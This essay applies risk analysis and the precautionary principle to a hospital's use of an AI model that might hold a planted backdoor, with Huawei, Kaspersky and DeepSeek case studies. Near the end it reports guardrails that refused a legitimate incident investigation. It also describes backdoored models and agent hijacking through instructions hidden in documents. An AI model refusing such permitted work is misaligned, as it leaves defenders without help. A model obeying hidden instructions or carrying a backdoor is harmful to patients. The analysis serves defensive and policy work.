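Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk estimate only gives the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. A reader who wants the actual chance has to add what could happen if the argument is flawed. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument:

```
P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)
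```

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

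Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found one. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion a year.

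Some probability estimates are so small that no one could justify the confidence they imply. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at Oxford mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that he had overlooked something was surely higher.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A backdoor estimate can go wrong in all three ways. An analyst might assume that hidden harmful behaviour always needs an attacker, leave out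 one of the companies that fine-tuned the model, or wrongly multiply averages.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hospital group's assessment overlooked an attacker, and that with this attacker the event probability would be 5% a year. Both numbers are invented, like the rest of the worked case:

```
0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 6 in 10,000 a year
```

This is six times the headline figure but only about 1/67 of the break-even probability. The hospital group should give up the model only if the chance of having overlooked such an attacker reaches about 80%. The correction has more effect on spending, since the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk rises from £11,320 to about £68,000 a year.

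The correction also narrows the range of estimates. The illustrative low figure rises from 1 in 400,000 a year to about 1 in 2,000, and the high figure rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 400, so the two differ by a factor of about five instead of 800. This narrowing doesn't reflect any new knowledge about backdoors. At the low end, the answer now comes almost entirely from the guesses of 1% and 5%, and further work on the original estimate would hardly change it.

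Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty can lower a probability estimate as well as raise it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They also accept that no argument can rule out its own failure. An independent second argument can reduce the danger, and so can a "red team" whose job is to show that the risk is real. Independence is difficult for a hospital to achieve, because two consultants who both rely on the developer's account of its training data could easily miss the same attacker.

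### Attackers who respond to defences

An attacker can respond to stronger defenses by switching to an easier target, which an earthquake cannot do. Many methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists did not account for this difference. They used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, which multiplies the chance of an attack, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage it would cause. Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

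One reason is that threat depends on the other two terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has two AI models, one for discharge summaries and one for emergency triage. An attacker will try once to sabotage one of them. A successful attack would kill 50 people if it targeted the discharge model or 45 if it targeted the triage model, and the attacker will choose the target with more expected deaths. The hospital can spend its whole security budget on the discharge model or split it between the two.

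| Illustrative values only | No protection | All on discharge model | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, discharge model | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 8 |
| Chance of success, triage model | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 8 |
| Expected deaths if the attacker never switches | 10 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Expected deaths if the attacker can switch | 10 | 9 | 6.25 |

If neither model were protected, the attacker would choose the discharge model. An analyst who treats that choice as fixed will spend the whole budget protecting that model and expect to prevent 7.5 deaths. But the attacker then switches to the triage model, and the spending prevents only one death. Splitting the budget would prevent far more deaths, even though it looks worse when the attacker's choice is treated as fixed.

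The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), requested by Congress, found the department's analysis of natural hazards reasonably mature, since it could draw on historical data and physical models. According to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010), the review judged the department's overall framework generally appropriate but often badly applied. The Council kept threat, vulnerability and consequence as the terms of the analysis and recommended Risk = f(T,V,C), which leaves open how they combine. It also asked for more social science and more attention to how complicated each term becomes for terrorism.

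Cox and colleagues propose a game-theoretic alternative, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leads to the least harm:

```
t*(d) = the target the attacker would prefer if the defence is d
choose d to minimise the expected harm at t*(d)
```

This is still an expected-value calculation, but the probabilities change with the decision. To estimate them, the hospital has to know what the attacker wants, what the attacker can find out about its defences, and what else the attacker could do. The table assumes someone who wants to kill as many patients as possible and knows both success rates. A blackmailer would target whichever model the hospital most needed, and someone with a grudge against one patient would ignore the totals. If the attacker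 moved to another hospital, the first hospital would benefit but the country might not.

Backdoors complicate this because the attacker may have to act first. Someone who poisoned web pages two years ago can't change the backdoor after the hospital chooses its controls, though they may still choose when to trigger it. So controls the hospital adds later, such as checking doses against a drug database, can work better than ones the attacker knew about in advance.

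Attackers' preferences also affect the national version of the worked case, which assumes that the event probability stays at 1 in 10,000 when 100 hospital groups share a model. A shared model is a more attractive target. If that made an attack ten times as likely (another invented number), the average toll would rise from 0.5 deaths a year to 5. The model would still prevent 200, so the country should keep using it, but sharing would now increase the average harm instead of leaving it unchanged.

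Defenders can take clever attackers too seriously. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* reviews a decade in which the United States increased domestic security spending by more than $1 trillion in total. It finds the increase excessive and criticises officials for focusing on worst cases and exaggerating what terrorists could do. A hospital that assumed an all-knowing attacker was behind every model could waste money in the same way.

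### When the worst case has no clear limit

The illustrative severity of 50 deaths is a single number, but the real severity would be a range with some chance of much larger disasters. How much those disasters affect the average depends on how quickly probability falls as severity rises. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes soon become so unlikely that an analyst can ignore them. In a fat-tailed distribution, their probability falls more slowly than exponentially, and they can dominate the average.

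The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can undermine cost-benefit analysis altogether. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much a society should give up today to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. His argument has five steps:

1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. If future consumption is a fraction C of today's, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) times as much as it is now, where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a 90% fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much.
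2. Let y be the logarithm of C, so that disasters are large negative values of y. The expected worth of the extra unit is then an average over all possible futures, where f(y) is the probability density of y and β is a discount for time:

```
E[M] = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy
```

3. If y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, this average is finite, because the probability of a disaster shrinks faster than the worth of an extra unit grows.
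4. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited record that contains few disasters or none. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails.
5. In those tails, probability falls only as a power of y, while the worth of an extra unit grows exponentially. The average is therefore infinite, however much data people have collected.

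Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. This makes the average finite, so he doesn't conclude that society should give up everything it has. But the average then depends on the floor, and it grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises. This result, his "dismal theorem", means that the answer can depend on a number nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

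Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the dismal theorem holds only under strong assumptions. His example is a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might ban building within 100 metres of a fault after considering every earthquake likely to happen at least once a century, and then repeat the analysis with rarer earthquakes included. Usually the recommended distance soon stops changing much. If the dismal theorem applied, the distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and beyond, so no distance would be best.

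Weitzman's theorem gives an infinite expected loss only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. On a typical reading of those figures, the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, about twice the value Weitzman considers plausible. Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, since a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely the collision was. The infinity also disappears if the uncertain quantity has an upper limit. Nordhaus uses ice-core records to suggest a limit of about 12°C on the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

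Weitzman anticipated this last point and argued that a limit doesn't help much if nobody can say where it should be. That is a good reply about the climate, but the limit is much easier to find for a hospital. He also makes an exception for risks that affect only one small part of what a society has. One hospital group's model seems to fit that exception, because the deaths it could cause are limited to the number of patients the group treats.

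A limit of 500,000 deaths is not very comforting, so the table shows how much a fat tail could matter below it. It gives the average number of deaths per event after ruling out anything above the limit. The calculation assumes that a triggered backdoor always kills at least five people and that, without any limit, the chance of more than x deaths would be (5/x)^a. A disaster ten times as large is ten times less likely when a is 1, but only about three times less likely when a is 0.5.

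| Illustrative values only | Limit of 5,000 deaths | Limit of 50,000 | Limit of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail (a = 1) | 35 | 46 | 58 |
| Very fat tail (a = 0.5) | 158 | 500 | 1,580 |

At an event probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the average death toll would have to exceed 20,000 to cancel the two lives a year that the model saves. All of these figures are far lower. At the high estimate of 1 in 500, the threshold falls to 1,000 deaths, and only the bottom-right figure exceeds it. That figure depends on a very fat tail and a real possibility that the backdoor kills nearly every patient before anyone stops it. The illustrative hospital group has 5,000 deaths in an ordinary year, so staff would surely notice the extra deaths long before the backdoor had killed that many patients.

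The limit on harm is less certain if the model can affect people other than the hospital's own patients. A model that could also change a pharmacy's stock orders or send software updates to other hospitals could harm people the hospital never treats. The same backdoored weights might also run in power stations or water companies. An analyst can't rule out this wider harm by counting one hospital's patients, but the hospital can check what its own copy of the model has permission to do.

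### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Suppose the victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, and the mugger promises ten quadrillion days of happy life. The expected gain is ten days, so someone who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet. If the victim lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer. Threats work in the same way, and anyone willing to imagine a large enough catastrophe could argue against almost any technology.

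In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One case he has in mind is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but most players win very little, so someone who paid a fortune to play would almost certainly end up poor. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces Monton's proposal to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 as a solution to this puzzle.

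Any such rule needs a cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon is usually credited with one of 1 in 10,000, which is also the worked case's illustrative probability of the event in a year. The probability is about 1 in 3.65 million for a single day, which is below the cut-off, and about 1 in 1,000 for ten years, which is above it. The hospital group therefore can't use Buffon's cut-off to decide whether to ignore the backdoor until someone chooses a period, and the rule doesn't specify one. Seat belts raise the same issue, because the risk on one journey is tiny but adds up over a lifetime of driving.

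*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) identifies a related flaw. Whether an outcome falls below a probability cut-off can depend on how finely someone describes it. If an analyst splits the backdoor event by drug, ward and date, each version becomes unlikely enough to ignore, although the total danger to patients is the same.

They repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. But a hospital that ignored the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes would still ignore the worked case's backdoor, whether it killed 50 patients or all 500,000. If it killed all of them, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a year, against two lives saved, and it is hard to defend a rule that would still have the hospital run the model.

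Another defence of ignoring small probabilities is based on the quality of the evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that there are sometimes good reasons to round them down to zero. Nobody can measure the probability of a backdoor, but that does not necessarily make it small enough for this argument to apply. Researchers have shown that planting a backdoor takes few resources, and there is no comparable evidence that attackers would never try.

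Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of resisting the mugger has a serious drawback. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

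In their terminology, accepting every trade is reckless, because it gives up a sure thing for almost no chance of a huge reward, and refusing at some point is timid, because it turns down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. But a limit also has odd results, such as making the value of helping people here depend on how many good lives there are in distant galaxies.

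A moderate response is to give bad outcomes extra weight. Beckstead and Thomas describe a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, risk-weighted expected utility, which applies a function r to the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. In the worked case, measured against doing without the model, a normal year saves two lives and a year with a triggered backdoor costs a net 48:

```
value = −48 + r(0.9999) × 50
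```

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value, and the answer is 1.995 lives a year. A cautious hospital might use r(p) = p², which roughly doubles the weight on the disaster but lowers the answer only to 1.990. To reject the model, the hospital would have to treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as if it were 1 in 25. Buchak's theory therefore allows even quite risk-averse people to run the model. It doesn't solve the mugger problem, though, because a large enough reward still outweighs any small probability unless there is a limit on how much a reward can be worth.

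These paradoxes are a poor reason to distrust the worked case, because its result doesn't depend on a remote possibility of enormous harm. The illustrative backdoor has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, compared with 1 in 10^21 for the devil's last ticket, and its expected death toll is 0.25% of the number of lives the model saves. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to existential risk from AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

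A backdoor would become a Pascalian risk if somebody claimed that it could kill everyone on Earth. With about 8 billion lives at stake, a probability of 1 in 4 billion a year would offset the two lives that the hospital group's model saves. The argument about flawed estimates seems to make this worse, since no analyst can be sure of being right to within 1 in 4 billion. Ord and colleagues consider the same difficulty for dropping a pencil, and answer that when there is no plausible way for an action to destroy the world, refusing to act seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. That reply covers a model that only drafts discharge summaries for a clinician to sign, but not one that could send orders to a laboratory handling dangerous viruses. A hospital with such a model should remove that permission before arguing about the probability.

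## What does the precautionary principle require?

The precautionary principle can require anything from cheap extra checks to a complete ban, depending on the version. All versions allow action without a reliable probability, which makes them attractive for a risk like a backdoor. In the worked case, which uses invented numbers, the mildest version supports closer checks on the model. The strictest would require the hospital group to give up the model, and two more patients would die each year as a result.

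### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's environmental summit in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By that standard, a hospital can't refuse to check its model's suggested doses against a drug database merely because nobody has proved that the model has a backdoor. But Principle 15 doesn't specify how much to spend, and someone who maximises expected value could accept it without changing any decisions.

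The strong form forbids an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to this, saying that activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand their potential harm. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Nobody could meet that burden for backdoors, because no existing test can show that a large language model has none. The strong form would therefore forbid every large language model.

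The European Commission took a middle position in its *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000). It said regulators should start with a scientific evaluation and invoke the principle only when that evaluation identifies a possible danger but leaves its size uncertain. Any measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat like cases alike, and be consistent with existing measures for similar risks. Regulators should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measure as evidence improves. The Commission held that a total ban is not always proportionate, though it is sometimes the only possible response.

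### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The decision-maker finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

```
choose the option a that maximises  [ min over s of v(a, s) ]
```

Here v(a, s) is the value of option a if the world is in state s. The table applies the rule to the hospital group, counting lives saved or lost compared with not using the model. The monitoring row assumes, as in an earlier illustration, that staff find the backdoor after a month and that about four patients die.

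| Illustrative values only | Ordinary year | Year with a triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model as it is | 2 saved | 48 lost |
| Run it with closer monitoring | 2 saved | 2 lost |
| Do without the model | 0 | 0 |

Maximin recommends doing without the model, even when monitoring has cut the worst outcome to a net loss of two lives. It would do so even if the event had only a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening. Harsanyi ridiculed the rule for ignoring probabilities in this way. In his example, a New Yorker with a tedious job and a good offer in Chicago would have to turn the offer down because the plane to Chicago might crash.

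The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agrees that maximin is a bad general rule but defends it for a limited class of cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he takes three conditions from Rawls and adds a fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care little about any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
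3. The options that maximin rejects have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The threats under consideration are realistic.

The worked case largely meets the first condition, since its illustrative range of event probabilities rests mostly on judgement. But the group has some reason to think the probability is below the break-even point of 4% a year, and maximin doesn't use that information.

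The second condition fails because the gain above the guaranteed minimum is two lives a year, which a hospital can't treat as unimportant. If the model only made paperwork slightly faster, and a backdoor could still kill 50 patients, there would be a good case for maximin.

Most people would probably say that 50 deaths are an outcome the group could hardly accept, especially if an attacker had caused them, though this is partly a moral question. But on the illustrative numbers, refusing the model for 25 years would also result in 50 deaths, one or two at a time.

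The mechanism is credible, because several teams have planted backdoors in open-weight models. The estimate of 50 deaths is less credible, because it depends on an invented chain of steps between a wrong dose and a death. A scenario in which a backdoor killed all 500,000 of the group's patients before anyone noticed would clearly fail the realism condition.

So Gardiner's conditions don't support giving up the model. Precaution is most persuasive when the options are otherwise nearly equal. For example, the conditions would support switching to a second model that helped patients just as much and had better provenance, because the group would sacrifice almost nothing.

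### When a loss would be permanent

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reserve the principle for ruin, by which they mean harm that is systemic and can't be undone, such as human extinction. Their argument is about repetition. If an activity carries a probability p of ruin each year, the chance of surviving n years is:

```
P(survival for n years) = (1 − p)^n
```

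However small the yearly risk of destruction p is, the chance of surviving n years falls towards zero as n grows. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of survival is 99% over a century but 37% over 10,000 years. A good average outcome doesn't offset this risk, because a society that destroys itself gets none of the benefits of later years.

A triggered backdoor in the worked case isn't ruin in this sense. The illustrative group would on average suffer one such event in 10,000 years and lose 50 patients, while the model would save 20,000 over the same period. The national version, with 5,000 deaths, is far more serious, but a country would recover from it. Taleb and colleagues take a similar view of nuclear power, whose dangers they consider mostly local and manageable with ordinary risk management. They apply the ban to genetically modified crops, but many biologists dispute that,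 so people who accept the rule can still disagree about what counts as a realistic path to ruin.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the principle is incoherent. Every option in most decisions carries some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all, including doing nothing. In the worked case, running the model might let an attacker kill 50 patients. Refusing it means two more deaths a year, on the same invented numbers, and nobody has shown that refusal is safe. The strong form therefore forbids the hospital group from using the model and from doing without it.

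Sunstein thinks people are able to draw conclusions from the principle in practice because they look at only some of the risks. A backdoor is new, malicious and easy to imagine, so people notice it more readily than the familiar problem of patients dying because a tired doctor missed a drug interaction.

Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the objection defeats only a version of the principle that leaves out the details. A usable version must specify how much harm, and how much evidence of it, would justify a precaution, and what that precaution is. Steel also requires proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that decision-makers should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

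Suppose the hospital group adopts the version "if there is a credible way for an option to cause deaths, reject it". This forbids using the model, but it also forbids refusing it, because refusal leads to two deaths a year. The version therefore fails the consistency test, and the group has to adjust it. "If there is a credible way for an option to kill 50 people in one event, reject it" still forbids using the model as it is. But it permits refusal, which never causes 50 deaths at once, and it permits running the model with monitoring that would catch a backdoor after about four deaths. Efficiency then favours monitoring over refusal, because monitoring keeps the model's benefit.

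This answers the charge of incoherence, but the outcome now depends heavily on how the harm condition is worded. A limit on deaths in a single event doesn't count deaths that happen one at a time, and refusing the model across 100 hospital groups would result in 200 such deaths every year. An official who wanted to ban the model could choose wording that left them out. Steel's tests can't prevent that, but they do require the official to put the wording in writing, where others can object to it.

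### Ignoring small risks or overpaying to remove them

Governments apply the principle under pressure from people who are bad at judging small probabilities. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a random loss. Bids were on average close to the expected loss when the loss was fairly likely, but when its probability was 1%, they split between people who offered nothing and people who offered far more than the expected loss. A hospital board could divide the same way, and the average of its members' views might look sensible even though no member held it.

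When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it is and almost stop considering how likely it is, which Sunstein (2002) calls probability neglect. He cites an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 loss, which arouses little emotion, the medians at the same probabilities were $1 and $18.

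A poisoned medical model is the kind of outcome that provokes this reaction. The worked case's illustrative probability of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times smaller than the smallest probability in either experiment, so public opinion probably won't track it well. Hospitals will probably spend too little on the risk until an incident occurs, and then politicians may demand the removal of every model from the same country, whatever the cost.

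### Huawei in British 5G networks

Governments have excluded technology suppliers because they feared a hidden function that they couldn't prove existed. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, is the best-documented case because Britain had inspected its equipment for years. Huawei paid for the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in 2010, and a board led by British security officials oversaw it. The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way to find a backdoor.

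The board's 2019 report described serious and persistent defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so known flaws might survive in the old copies. The centre also struggled to confirm that the software running in British networks was built from the source code it had inspected. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. The inspectors had found poor workmanship, which any attacker might exploit, and no backdoor.

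In January 2020 the UK government barred Huawei from the sensitive core of 5G networks and limited it to 35% of the rest. This was a well-designed precaution because it kept a cheap supplier while limiting how much of the network one company could disable. A health service could limit AI models in a similar way. If no more than 35 of the 100 illustrative hospital groups ran the same model, a triggered backdoor would kill at most 1,750 people instead of 5,000, though the country would have more models to audit.

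That July, the government went further and banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020. It also ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It cited a change in American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC thought it could no longer vouch for equipment redesigned around unfamiliar parts. Ministers expected the year's decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

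The removal order is harder to defend than the cap. New evidence prompted it, as the European Commission's criteria would require, and a seven-year deadline let operators replace much of the equipment as it aged. But that evidence concerned future equipment, and the order also covered equipment that Huawei had already supplied. The order exempted Huawei's older 2G, 3G and 4G equipment, which is odd if the fear was a hidden function that China could use at any time. Pressure from Washington surely played a part.

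### Kaspersky antivirus software

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security advised users to replace antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The office based its advice on the software's access to users' computers and did not claim to have found a backdoor. Antivirus software can read and change almost everything on a computer, and it keeps an encrypted connection to its maker for updates. The Russian state could force Kaspersky to misuse that connection, or misuse it without the company's knowledge. Kaspersky called the warning political and sued, but German courts upheld it that spring.

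The American government removed Kaspersky from federal systems in 2017. That year, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency worker. Kaspersky replied that its product had collected the files because they contained malware, and that it had deleted them. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned all sales of the software in the country, and banned updates from the end of September. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* summarises the reasoning: Russian law compels companies to help the intelligence services, so the software's privileged access was an unacceptable risk however well it performed. Kaspersky said it had offered to let an independent party verify its products.

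Germany's measure was proportionate. Several other antivirus products did the same job at a similar price, so users gave up very little, and private users remained free to ignore the advice. The American ban was less clearly proportionate, since home computers hold few state secrets, but a malicious update could have hit a great many computers at once. The ban also caused problems when Kaspersky moved its American customers to another company's antivirus product, and some of them complained that it had appeared on their computers without warning.

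The Kaspersky reasoning applies only partly to an open-weight model. An antivirus company can change its product on a customer's computer at any time, but a model's developer can't change a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. A government that wanted a backdoor in the hospital's model would have had to get it added before the download, or wait for the hospital to install a new version.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

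The US Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grew out of the 2017 Kaspersky directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security used the act to order civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have, though it didn't publish the order until 20 October. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It doesn't cover national security systems, which come under separate authorities.

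Many bodies had acted earlier. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bans at NASA and the House of Representatives within days of each other in January 2025. Taiwan has prohibited Chinese AI in all its government agencies, according to Lokmat Times' *Chinese CCP-influenced AI sparks outrage as Taiwan imposes government-wide ban* (2025). Taiwan's National Security Bureau had found that several models posed security risks and gave answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line.

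DHS's main argument is that DeepSeek's own service stores users' information on servers in China, where the state has wide powers to obtain it. The order's only suspicion about the models, as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is based on research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order's footnotes cite that research, DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House committee report, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A flaw in a phone app is not evidence about the weights, and an agency that runs the weights on its own servers sends no data to China.

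The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and asked Washington to revoke it. US government testers compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task (CAISI, 2026). These results do little to support the analyst quoted in Chinese state outlet Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, who expects the ban to raise American agencies' AI costs substantially.

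Compliance may cost more than the replacement. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), many federal contractors now have to check whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in their government work, and report any use they find within three business days. Checking could be difficult because the name covers a family of models. CrowdStrike notes that people also use "R1" for smaller models from other developers that were further trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A contractor may not know that a product contains one of these models.

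The ban on DeepSeek's hosted service and app is proportionate, since we know how data could leak and there are many substitutes. The evidence for banning self-hosted weights is much weaker, though this precaution also places little burden on most agencies. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies could apply for exceptions and that DHS must review the order every year, both of which are consistent with the European Commission's approach. The order is less successful at treating similar cases alike. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that it names no other Chinese developer, although security officials have also worried about Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that some of the order's privacy concerns could apply to American models.

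### What CAISI's evaluations tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and tests AI models for the US government, could supply better evidence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked CAISI to assess the risks of adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). CAISI has since published findings on several Chinese models, but none of the findings listed in the table include a test for backdoors.

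| Models | When CAISI published | What the published findings cover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, political narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Ability, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards against misuse |
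| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Hacking ability, safeguards against misuse |

The security results are still useful to a hospital. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads, so a hospital model that reads referral letters would be exposed to this attack. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

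Chinese models have different weaknesses, which a rule based on nationality would ignore. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model, though custom-built attacks succeeded against it sooner than against closed American models. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers little besides hacking, and reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

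None of this is strong evidence for or against backdoors, because how easily a model can be hijacked doesn't show whether it has one. CAISI may have run tests that it hasn't published, but the public evidence barely changes the probability that any of these models has a backdoor.

Just Security argues that governments should test first and restrict afterwards, partly because a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. It estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $60 million a year, far less than the £2 billion that Britain expected to spend on Huawei. But it also says that testers can measure whether a model has backdoors, which is too optimistic given the limits of Microsoft's scanner.

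### The case against exclusion

The strongest example for critics of excluding Chinese models is Hugging Face's response to the intrusion of July 2026. Its investigators needed an AI model to analyse the attacker's commands and code. They first tried leading American models over the internet, but the models' guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. They then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Justin Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues that a blanket ban would have left an American company less able to defend itself, and that nobody would have noticed this until the emergency.

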